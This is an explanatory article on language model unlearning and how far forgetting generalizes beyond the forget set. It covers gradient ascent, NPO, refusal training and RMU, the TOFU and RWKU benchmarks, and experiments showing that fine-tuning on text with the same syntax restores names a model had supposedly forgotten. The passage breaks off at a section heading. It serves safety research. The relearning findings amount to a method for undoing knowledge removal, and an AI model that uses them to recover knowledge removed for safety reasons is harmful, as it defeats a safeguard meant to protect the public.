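# How far language model unlearning generalizes beyond the forget set

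## What a forget set is and how far forgetting could reach beyond it

Machine unlearning means removing specified knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Interest in unlearning for large language models comes mostly from privacy, copyright and safety. A private person may ask a company to delete information about them from its model, a publisher may object to a model reproducing its novels, and a developer may want to reduce a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens before releasing it. In each case, the developer starts with a trained model and a limited number of example texts, then trains the model further in a way meant to remove the knowledge.

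Those example texts make up the forget set. They can be prose passages or question-answer pairs. Another collection, the retain set, holds examples of what the model should still know. Developers mix some of these examples into the further training to limit the damage, and keep some for testing. The forget set is usually small, but there is no obvious limit to the number of ways someone could ask for the information in it.

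One fact used in SUITE, the benchmark from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), is that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A forget set aimed at this fact might contain one question about the timing, with its answer. The timing is the target fact, and the question and answer are only one surface form of it, meaning one choice of words, syntax, format and language. A user can ask for the same fact in many other forms.

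### The retrained model as a standard

The classical standard for unlearning is a model that never saw the data to be forgotten. Let $D$ be the training data and $D_f$ the part to forget. Retraining on $D$ without $D_f$ gives the reference model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls unlearning exact only if the resulting parameters have the same probability distribution as those from retraining. Matching the retrained model on a finite list of prompts is not enough. This definition also settles how far forgetting should reach, because an exactly unlearned model responds to a paraphrase or translation of the forgotten texts as a model trained without them would.

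One obstacle is the compute that retraining takes. Pretraining Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (Eldan and Russinovich, *Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023). A deeper obstacle is that most requests are to remove a fact, while the definition covers only removing data. Many documents mention the Challenger disaster, so a model retrained without one of them will still answer "73 seconds". *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding every training passage behind a fact to looking for a needle in a haystack.

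In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) dropped the goal of matching a model retrained without the forget set. They treat the set as a sample of a wider concept and require unlearning to generalize to similar prompts outside it. A forget set can therefore be either a complete list of the data whose influence must be removed or a few examples of the knowledge to forget. Most of the difficulty over how far forgetting reaches comes from using the set as examples.

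### What the training minimizes

In practice developers settle for approximate methods, which minimize a loss over the forget set, usually with an added term for the retain set $D_r$. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the probability under the original model. Gradient ascent (GA) minimizes

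$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

Ordinary training raises this log-probability. Gradient ascent lowers it, on the assumption that reversing the optimization undoes what the model learned from the forget set. But log-probability has no lower bound, and the updates do not shrink once an answer has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability deteriorates and its output becomes gibberish. The loss is also a poor measure of what the model will still say. When Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss had risen to about 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with nonsense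 or blank space, and ordinary questions with nonsense.

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forget term instead. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the answer's present probability as a fraction of its original one. The loss is then

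$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by the weight $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer's probability falls below its original value. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.18, so further training has much less effect on it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every weight approaches 1 and the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Developers often add the retain term to NPO as well.

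Refusal training gives the model something to say in place of the answer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, pair each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer", written $y_{\text{idk}}$ below, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

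A variant borrows direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. In the form that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes, the refusal is the better answer and the forget-set answer the worse one. Let $r_{\text{idk}}$ be the refusal's present probability as a fraction of its original one, just as $r$ is for the forget-set answer. The loss can then be written as

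$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r}{r_{\text{idk}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Deleting $r_{\text{idk}}$ from this expression leaves NPO, up to a factor of two. The label needs some care, since Jin and colleagues also run a method called DPO but use fabricated descriptions as the better answers, which trains the model to answer falsely and not to decline.

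Representation methods such as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) change the model's hidden activations instead of acting on its output probabilities. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes how RMU steers the activations produced by forget texts towards a random direction while keeping the activations produced by retain texts near their original values.

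All of these losses are averages over listed texts. None has a term for the fact of when Challenger broke up, so unlearning can affect the answer to an unlisted question only by changing parameters that also help produce that answer.

### Steps away from the forget text

How much of this spillover a developer should want depends on the question. The table starts from the forget-set question and moves outward.

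| Step | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| The same text | How many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart? | Forget |
| A paraphrase | How long into its flight did Challenger come apart? | Forget |
| Another format | Fill the gap: "Challenger broke apart … seconds after liftoff." Or choose: 41, 58, 73 or 90 seconds? | Forget |
| A reversed question | Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Forget |
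| Another language | Combien de secondes après le décollage Challenger s'est-elle désintégrée ? | Forget |
| An extra inference | How many seconds into the flight did the shuttle disaster of January 1986 happen? | Forget |
| Another fact about the disaster | Which part of the booster failed? | Disputed |
| A fact about a different shuttle | In what year did Columbia break up on re-entry? | Disputed, usually keep |

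Every question down to the extra inference relies on the same link between Challenger and 73 seconds, and removing the fact for only one phrasing is of little use to someone who wants it gone. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) makes generalization to unseen but similar prompts, including paraphrases, one of four criteria for unlearning. The reversed question belongs here because, as Eldan and Russinovich explained using Harry Potter, unlearning has to remove the link between two entities, while the model may keep both entities. Multiple-choice results need some caution because a model that has lost the fact entirely will still pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time. If the model still reveals the fact in a form that the forget set did not contain, the failure is under-forgetting.

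Challenger lifted off at 11:38:00 Florida time and broke apart at 11:39:13. A model that retains both times can recover the 73 seconds by subtraction. The number is therefore an implied fact, meaning one that follows from other facts the model retains. To prevent this inference, the developer would have to remove one of the clock times as well, though nobody asked for that.

The last two rows are in dispute partly because unlearning requests are vague. If the request covers only the timing, the model should still know that a rubber O-ring seal in the booster failed. If it covers the whole disaster, the seal is a target fact that the forget set omits. Maini and colleagues distinguish forgetting one answer about a person (instance level) from forgetting everything about that person (entity level), and no training loss indicates which of the two a developer intended. Peleg and colleagues draw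 the boundary around the disaster, so the model should forget the failed seal but still know the year of Challenger's first flight.

Requests to forget the Challenger accident rarely cover Columbia, and most researchers would call a loss of knowledge about Columbia over-forgetting, meaning damage to knowledge outside the target. But many texts about one accident discuss the other, and a model retrained without those texts would probably know less about both, so comparison with a retrained model does not fully support that label. When the forget set stands for a broad category, as harmful prompts do for Yao and colleagues, part of the aim is for forgetting to spread to related examples outside the set.

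### From strings to subjects

Early work on language models aimed for the kinds of forgetting near the top of that table. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied gradient ascent to memorized passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen, a criterion that covered the exact string but not paraphrases. A year later Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove a whole subject, the Harry Potter books, from Llama-2-7B. They decided against simply reversing the loss because this would also damage ordinary language. On a passage in which Harry introduces himself, for example, it would damage the model's command of "my name is". Instead they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, with generic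 substitutes, and trained the model towards estimates of what a model that had not read the books would predict. On 300 test prompts, their score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. But the model still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian brought out Harry Potter facts very easily. Eldan and Russinovich also expected the model to forget some things beyond the books themselves, warning that it might lose the Wikipedia article about them too.

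### TOFU and RWKU

Two testbeds have since supplied much of the evidence. The first is TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed of the field. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, on topics such as birthplace, genre, prizes and parents' occupations. They taught the pairs to a model by fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. No pretraining text mentions these people, so the model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning data, which the experimenter controls. Producing the reference model takes only a fine-tuning run on the remaining authors. Questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general show how far any damage spreads.

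TOFU tests forgetting more narrowly than it tests damage. Its measure is the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The question keeps its wording from the forget set, so a good result doesn't show whether forgetting reaches most of the steps in the table. Maini and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that unlearning changes a model's outputs only near a particular query.

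In RWKU, which is closer to a real request, Jin and colleagues chose 200 famous people whom models had already learned about in pretraining, including Stephen King, and supplied only their names. The developer therefore has to produce a forget set, for instance by asking the model to write about the person. The 13,131 probes for forgotten knowledge include fill-in-the-blank items, direct and reversed questions, multiple choice, and questions in French, German and Spanish. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring facts. For example, after unlearning King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

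In this more realistic setting, the retrained reference model is too expensive to produce, and models differ in which questions they can answer before unlearning. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Before any unlearning, the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 76.4 on the direct questions and the smaller Phi-3 Mini scored 47.4, so a low score for Phi-3 afterwards is partly due to questions it already couldn't answer.

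Both testbeds, and most later ones, score answers in one or more of three ways. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, adjusted for length. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. For judged correctness, a person or another language model reads the answer and decides whether it reveals the fact. These scores can disagree badly. If the reference is "It broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff", the false answer "It broke apart 41 seconds after liftoff" has a ROUGE-L recall of 6/7, while the correct answer "73" has only 1/7. Probability can also mislead, because a model may stop giving the right answer as its top answer but still assign it nearly the same probability as before.

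### Five views of what governs the reach

Researchers hold five main views on how far forgetting reaches. Some hold that unlearning makes certain answers improbable after certain prompts but leaves the information in the model, where a different prompt can still bring it out. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this symptom form-dependent bias. Others think the forget set is too narrow, and expect the same losses to remove a fact more generally once the examples include paraphrases, reversed questions and other formats. A third group emphasizes the training objective, since gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and RMU change different things and might generalize differently from identical examples. How the model learned the fact may also determine the reach, since a fact learned from one question-answer pair repeated during fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one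 learned from thousands of news reports. A fifth view is that forgetting already reaches too far, and that the more urgent problem is the loss of related facts outside the forget set.

These views are partly compatible, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer enlarges the forget set and keeps the objective fixed. If the original set was merely too narrow, forgetting should extend to some kinds of question that the larger set still lacks. If unlearning works on wordings, every new form of question will need its own examples. With the forget set fixed, do objectives differ in how far forgetting spreads, or only in how much damage they do? Does unlearning work the same way on an invented author's birthplace, learned through brief fine-tuning, as on a fact about Stephen King? And when forgetting extends to reversed and translated questions about the 73 seconds,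 can the model still answer questions about the O-ring and Columbia?

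## The view that unlearning suppresses wordings rather than facts

The case for this view begins with the loss. For a question $q$ whose answer $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, write it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi_t},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $a_t$ after the question and the earlier part of the answer. Gradient ascent raises this sum. Every term concerns one token after one particular stretch of text, so training can raise the total by making any of the tokens unlikely in its place, including tokens that have nothing to do with the fact. One TOFU answer opens with "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", repeats the date of birth, and reaches the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, after nineteen other words. If the model merely stops opening its answers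 with "The full name", its loss on this text rises, even if it still knows who was born in Kuwait City on that day.

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question also add up to one, so any probability the forget-set answer loses goes to other answers. Suppose a model gives its usual sentence a probability of 90%, a rewording with the same content 8%, and everything else 2%. If training pushes the usual sentence down to 5% and the rest keep their proportions, the rewording rises to 76%. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. In one of the paper's examples, a small Llama model was trained with NPO to forget which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Training cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English,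 the fact it was supposed to forget.

To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues sampled other answers from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both began by raising the probabilities of answers that were already likely under the original model, which were also the closest in meaning to the forgotten ones. These probabilities later fell under gradient ascent, as the model broke down, but stayed high under NPO.

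*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearned models still give reworded TOFU answers a probability of up to 17.48%. This figure calls for more caution, because in the same tests a model that never saw TOFU's fictional authors gives the correct answers about 15% when the questions are reworded. Much of an answer's length-adjusted probability comes from ordinary words that any model could guess.

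### How one update reaches another question

A short calculation gives the size of the change that an update on one text makes to the answer to another question. Let $F$ be the forget set and $D$ any other set of questions and answers. Let $\mathcal{L}_F$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$ be the average losses on them, with gradients $g_F$ and $g_D$ at the current parameters $\theta$. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ moves the model to

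$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F.$$

Expanding the loss on $D$ to first order around $\theta$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \langle \theta'-\theta,\; g_D\rangle = \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle.$$

The loss on $D$ therefore changes by about the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. Kim and colleagues derive the rule in this form. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) had already used the same inner product, under the name G-effect, to compare unlearning losses.

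When $D$ is the forget set, the change is $\eta\lVert g_F\rVert^2$, which is never negative. For a paraphrase, the ratio $\langle g_F,g_D\rangle/\lVert g_F\rVert^2$ measures how much of the effect carries over. If the gradients are orthogonal, the paraphrase elicits the answer as easily as before. If the inner product is negative, the update makes the answer to the paraphrase more likely. Adding a retain set $R$, as GradDiff does, subtracts $\eta\langle g_R,g_D\rangle$ from the change, so retain examples protect whatever shares their gradients, which can include a way of phrasing things.

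Kim and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic for single steps. It predicts the direction of each effect and which sets will be harmed most, but the gradients change as the model changes, so they recompute the inner products throughout training. The rule also doesn't favor any of the five views. Two questions about Challenger's 73 seconds may have similar gradients because the model uses the same stored fact for both, but questions about different people may also have similar gradients because they use the same words in the same order. The view that unlearning removes wordings therefore needs evidence that shared wording matters more than shared facts.

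### A toy example

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the model's score for the right answer under wording $i$ is

$$s_i = f + w_i,$$

where $f$ is a fact term common to all wordings and $w_i$ belongs to wording $i$ alone. Unlearning lowers the average score over $n$ trained wordings. The gradient of that average is 1 for $f$ and $1/n$ for each trained $w_i$. After steps of total size $S$, the fact term has fallen by $S$ and each trained wording term by $S/n$. The score under a trained wording has therefore fallen by $S(1+1/n)$. An unseen wording has lost only the $S$ that came off the fact term, which is a fraction

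$$\frac{S}{S(1+1/n)} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the trained fall. With one trained wording, the unseen one falls half as far. With ten, it falls ten elevenths as far.

Extra wordings help because developers usually stop once the trained questions look forgotten, not because the score on the unseen wording falls further in the same number of steps. Lowering the trained scores by 10 points takes 5 points off the fact term with one wording and about 9.1 with ten. The fact term's share of the drop also depends on how strongly the wording affects the score. If the wording term counts three times as much, so that $s_i = f + 3w_i$, the share becomes $n/(n+9)$, which is a tenth for one wording and about half for ten.

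In the reverse case, ten facts share a single wording term. Each update lowers that term by the full step and each fact term by a tenth of it, so the wording term accounts for ten elevenths of every answer's fall. Training the model to answer other questions in the same wording would restore the shared term and undo most of the forgetting, without mentioning any of the ten facts.

Something like the shared term also appears in the damage unlearning does elsewhere. When Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster using an older training set, they also asked unrelated questions in the same form as the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. NPO reduced accuracy on these from 36% to 26%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 86% to 85%. GradDiff reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions to 6%, but general knowledge also fell to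 64%.

### Templates and names

Yoon, Hong and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this view in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They targeted the questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the author's full name. Nearly all of these questions begin the same way, and so do many of the answers.

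They divided the tokens of each answer into two groups. Keyword tokens spell out the author's name, and template tokens make up the generic phrasing around it. They then followed the ratio

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}},$$

where each loss is an average over the tokens in that group. A ratio of 1 means that unlearning has suppressed both groups equally. On the original forget set the ratio rose steadily as unlearning went on, so the phrasing was becoming improbable faster than the names. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the repetition. Questions and answers reinforce the same pattern, and the updates pile up on it.

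Gradient ascent may make the imbalance worse. In Li and colleagues' analysis, it pushes on a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so a token that has dropped to 0.1 is pushed 90 times as hard as one at 0.99. Once the template's tokens begin to lose probability, they take up a growing share of each update. This would also help to explain how Yao and colleagues could see a forget-set loss of 60 in a model that still gave harmful replies.

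A rising ratio doesn't prove that the model retains the names, since both losses could be high. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of its old answer, up to the word "is", and let it continue. It produced the right name about 90% of the time, even at stages of unlearning where it rarely did so from the question alone. The model therefore still had the names of most of these authors but usually couldn't retrieve them from the question alone.

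### Fine-tuning that brings the names back

If unlearning mostly removes a way of phrasing answers, retraining the model on that phrasing should restore the names, even when the new text never mentions the people concerned. Researchers already knew that further training on harmless text can restore forgotten material, an effect they call benign relearning. They usually attributed it to a shared topic, as when text about Harry Potter restores knowledge of Harry Potter.

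Yoon and colleagues built two fine-tuning sets to separate topic from syntax. One contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the other contained questions asking for the full names of authors in the retain set. They measured syntactic similarity with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. They divided this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score between 0 and 1. Compared with the target questions, the same-topic set scored 0.23 and the same-syntax set scored 0.45.

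The table shows the share of forgotten names that came back in one set of runs.

| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, name questions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

Neither set could have taught the model the answers, because neither brought out a single name when Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had never seen the ten authors. The same-syntax set was also more effective after NPO and after SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods, but fine-tuning could still restore them completely. After refusal training and DPO, fine-tuning restored nearly all the names within a few steps. A smaller model, Phi-1.5B, also recovered names after training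 on other authors.

In the unlearned model, the gradients of the same-syntax set were much closer to those of the target questions than those of the same-topic set were. By the first-order rule, with the sign reversed because fine-tuning lowers the loss, this explains why fine-tuning on the same-syntax set restores the names and fine-tuning on the same-topic set does not. But the gradients were measured after unlearning, when the template tokens have a high loss and probably dominate every gradient that involves them. The measurement therefore explains the recovery better than it explains the effect of the first unlearning steps.

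Two further experiments did not use invented authors. In the first, Yoon and colleagues unlearned Harry Potter trivia from the original Llama-2-7B and tested ten questions of similar form. Passages about Harry brought back little, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions. Questions about other fictional worlds, such as one asking for Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised scores above their level before unlearning. Recovered knowledge can't explain that excess. Some of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all, because Llama-2-7B is a base model without chat training and GPT-4o scored each reply on how well it answered the question.

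The other experiment used a forget set of scientific prose, including a review of the enzyme ACE, and its test consisted of questions. One fine-tuning set was the same prose with the answers replaced by unrelated words, so that the enzyme appeared on the surface of "kayaks". The other was a list of nonsense questions in the same form as the test. Fine-tuning on the altered prose restored almost everything the model had unlearned after about 24 steps, and the nonsense questions restored much less. Resemblance to the forget text evidently mattered more than resemblance to the test. However, the altered prose still mentioned ACE and its variants, so it shared some of the forget text's topic as well as its syntax.

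### Paraphrasing the forget queries

The same reasoning suggests varying the forget questions so that they don't all share one template. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the name questions in different forms. One version describes a writer who "came into the world in Tel Aviv" and then asks for the name. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too much alike. In the examples they print, only the questions are reworded, not the answers. The rewriting reduced similarity to the same-syntax fine-tuning set from 0.45 to 0.22, about the level of the same-topic set.

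With the paraphrased forget set, the loss ratio settled near 1. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on name questions about other authors no longer brought any names back. When given the opening of its old answer again, the model produced the right name in 30% of cases after 25 unlearning steps and in none later on, compared with about 90% in the earlier run. This is stronger evidence because the test involves no fine-tuning, so the result can't be due to a fine-tuning set that happens to resemble the new forget set less. Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as GPT-4o for writing the paraphrases.

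The model also forgot the names in fewer steps, which left less time for damage. On the retained authors, the average of ROUGE, answer probability and truth ratio rose from 0.16 to 0.31. On questions about real authors it rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and on world facts it stayed at about 0.61. The improvement on the retain set is large only in relative terms, since average answer probability rose from 0.004 to 0.060, whereas Wang and colleagues report about 0.97 for a Llama-2-7B that had learned only the retained authors. Even with paraphrases, the model was very unlikely to give the answers it was supposed to keep, and this wider loss may account for some of the missing names.

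The toy example doesn't predict the faster forgetting. In that model, giving each fact its own wording makes every score fall more slowly, because the facts no longer share a term that all the updates lower together. The uneven push described above may explain the faster forgetting, since more of each update may go to the names when there is no common template to collapse first. A developer could also aim at the names directly. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) weights each token to concentrate the forget loss on names, dates and other tokens specific to the target, rather than on function words and sentence patterns.

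### Where the argument is weaker

This effect is easier to find in TOFU because a language model wrote its questions to a common plan, and the full-name questions are among the most uniform. For the Harry Potter test, Yoon and colleagues chose ten questions with similar syntax. A forget set of letters, news reports and web pages would not share a single template that the updates could suppress, so the gap between suppressing a phrasing and forgetting the fact might be much smaller. But unlearning has also failed on new phrasings elsewhere. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports many more errors on the questions used for unlearning than on differently phrased ones.

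Edit distance is also a poor measure of syntax, because it compares characters and ignores grammar. In Yoon and colleagues' reanalysis of an earlier benchmark, passages about Harry Potter scored 0.19 against the Harry Potter trivia, and "Lorem ipsum" filler, which is mock Latin, scored 0.18. A score of 0.23 may therefore be little more than the background level for any two texts. Yoon and colleagues answer this objection with two other measures, which show that the same-topic and same-syntax sets do differ in syntax. By overlap in parts of speech, the same-topic set scored 0.34 and the same-syntax set 0.64. By shared fragments of parse trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a sentence, the scores were 0.15 and 0.50. Fine-tuning sets chosen by any of the three measures restored 60% to 80% of the names.

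A more serious difficulty is that the same-syntax questions share not only the targets' syntax but also their task, which is to give a name from the details of a birth. Fine-tuning on them might revive a general tendency to recall names from birth details rather than a sentence pattern. The paraphrase experiment is evidence against this, because the rewritten forget questions still ask for names from birth details, yet fine-tuning on the old name questions no longer recovered the forgotten answers. But unlearning was also more thorough in that experiment, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of syntax. A cleaner test would fine-tune on paraphrased name questions about other authors and on questions that copy the old template but ask for something else.

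Unlearning also carries over to some question formats that are absent from the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* describes gradient ascent on plain prose about famous people, with no questions in the forget set, which cut the probability of the right answer by 49% on fill-in-the-blank items and by 20% on multiple choice. Neither figure should be so large if unlearning removed only the exact sentences it trained on. The difference between them still fits a weaker version of the view, because a fill-in-the-blank answer such as "1947" uses tokens that training had suppressed, while a multiple-choice answer is a letter that training did not target.

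In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with a strict version of this view. They wrote 40 unsafe requests, each with two differently worded compliant answers and one refusal, and taught all three to Llama-3.2-3B in six different orders. Then they applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant answers. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, the other wording did too, and both ended up less likely than the refusal. The loss and the forget set were the same every time, so the form of the loss alone can't confine forgetting to one wording. The first-order rule is consistent with this, because the gradients depend on the parameters, which depend on the order in which the model learned its answers. The experiment concerns compliance with unsafe requests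 and varies the answers instead of the questions, but the claim that every wording always needs its own forget example is still too strong.

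## The view that the forget set is too narrow

When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased their forget questions, training with the same loss removed the names faster and more thoroughly. Supporters of the data view expect this to hold generally. They reason that training can make an answer improbable while leaving the fact intact, and that each additional phrasing of the question rules out some of the ways this can happen.

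Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, state the goal formally. They extend the forget set $D_f$ to an ideal forget set,

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f \cup \{x' : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f\},$$

where $x' \sim x$ means that the two texts carry the same information. The ideal set includes paraphrases and logical consequences that appear nowhere in the training data. No developer can write all of it down, so the view depends on whether a manageable sample makes the model forget the rest.

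### From one question to many

Forget-set augmentation means adding such a sample to the forget set before unlearning. One question-answer pair can show how the procedures differ. The question is "How many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart?" and the answer is "Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff." The variants of this pair below are only illustrations.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expands the forget set by having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each question and answer separately, twice each. A question might become "How long into its flight did Challenger come apart?" and its answer "The shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds after launch." For 20 TOFU authors, this turns 400 question-answer pairs into 1,200. GPT-3.5 Turbo also writes two wrong answers to each question, such as 58 seconds for the Challenger question, and these go into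 the retain set.

The wrong answers serve a purpose specific to this method, which leaves the original model's parameters alone. Ji and colleagues train a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to have no preference between words on the retain set. They then subtract its scores from those of the original model:

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y|x) = \ell(y|x) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{assistant}}(y|x).$$

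Here $\ell$ is a logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of forgetting. If the assistant favours "73" under many wordings, the subtraction lowers the logit of "73" under all of them. The wrong answers stop the assistant from favouring any plausible number of seconds.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, vary the questions more deliberately. They ask DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for four kinds of variant.

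| Kind | Challenger example |
|---|---|
| Simple | Can you tell me how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart? |
| Context | For a museum label, how many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart? |
| Noise | How meny secnds after liftof did Chalenger brake apart? |
| Logic | What stage of its flight had Challenger reached when it broke apart? |

The language model then writes a vague but relevant replacement answer to each variant, such as "Challenger broke apart during its ascent." A language model reasons about whether each replacement reveals the old information or introduces new sensitive details, and any answer that fails is sent back for rewriting. To add a format other than questions, the procedure also splits the approved answers in two, so that the model learns to continue "Challenger broke apart" with "during its ascent". Finally, Xu and colleagues mix in an equal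 amount of general data and train in the ordinary direction, which raises the probability of the replacements and lowers the probability of the number 73 only because other words become more likely.

BiForget, the procedure in *From Domains to Instances*, needs no second model to write the variants. The model that is about to undergo unlearning rephrases each statement from a different perspective or in a different style, perhaps as "Seventy-three seconds into the flight, Challenger disintegrated." The procedure keeps both versions and repeats the process at varying levels of randomness. To decide when to stop, it converts each text $x_i$ into a vector $h_i$ that represents its meaning and computes the average distance between pairs:

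$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\big).$$

Generation ends when another batch changes this average by less than 0.001.

Xu and colleagues justify using the model's own text with a bound. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the original texts to forget, $q$ the distribution of the synthetic ones, and $g$ the average gradient on each. If gradients differ by at most $L$ times the distance between two texts, then

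$$\lVert g(q)-g(p_f)\rVert \le L\,W_1(q,p_f),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that turns one distribution into the other. Synthetic texts close to the originals therefore give nearly the right update. But the bound doesn't show that a model's own texts are closer than another model's. Xu and colleagues assume this because the model learned from the originals. For Harry Potter, they found that its texts lay somewhat closer to the domain's keyword than texts from two other models, at distances of 14.9 against 18.0 and 19.7.

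All three procedures start with a suitable forget set. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study how to find one when the developer has only a request, a task they call forget-set curation. For the Challenger sentence, a curator might search the training corpus for news reports, quizzes and encyclopedia pages that repeat it, then pass those passages to the unlearning method. Jha and colleagues work with requests to stop models reproducing songs and books word for word. They retrieve passages by keyword ranking or exact matching and cut them into 100-character openings with 100-character continuations. The relevant text can be very scattered. In one corpus, five-word matches cover 94% of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the web pages that repeat its lyrics include a Python file and a sandwich review.

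### More examples can help or harm

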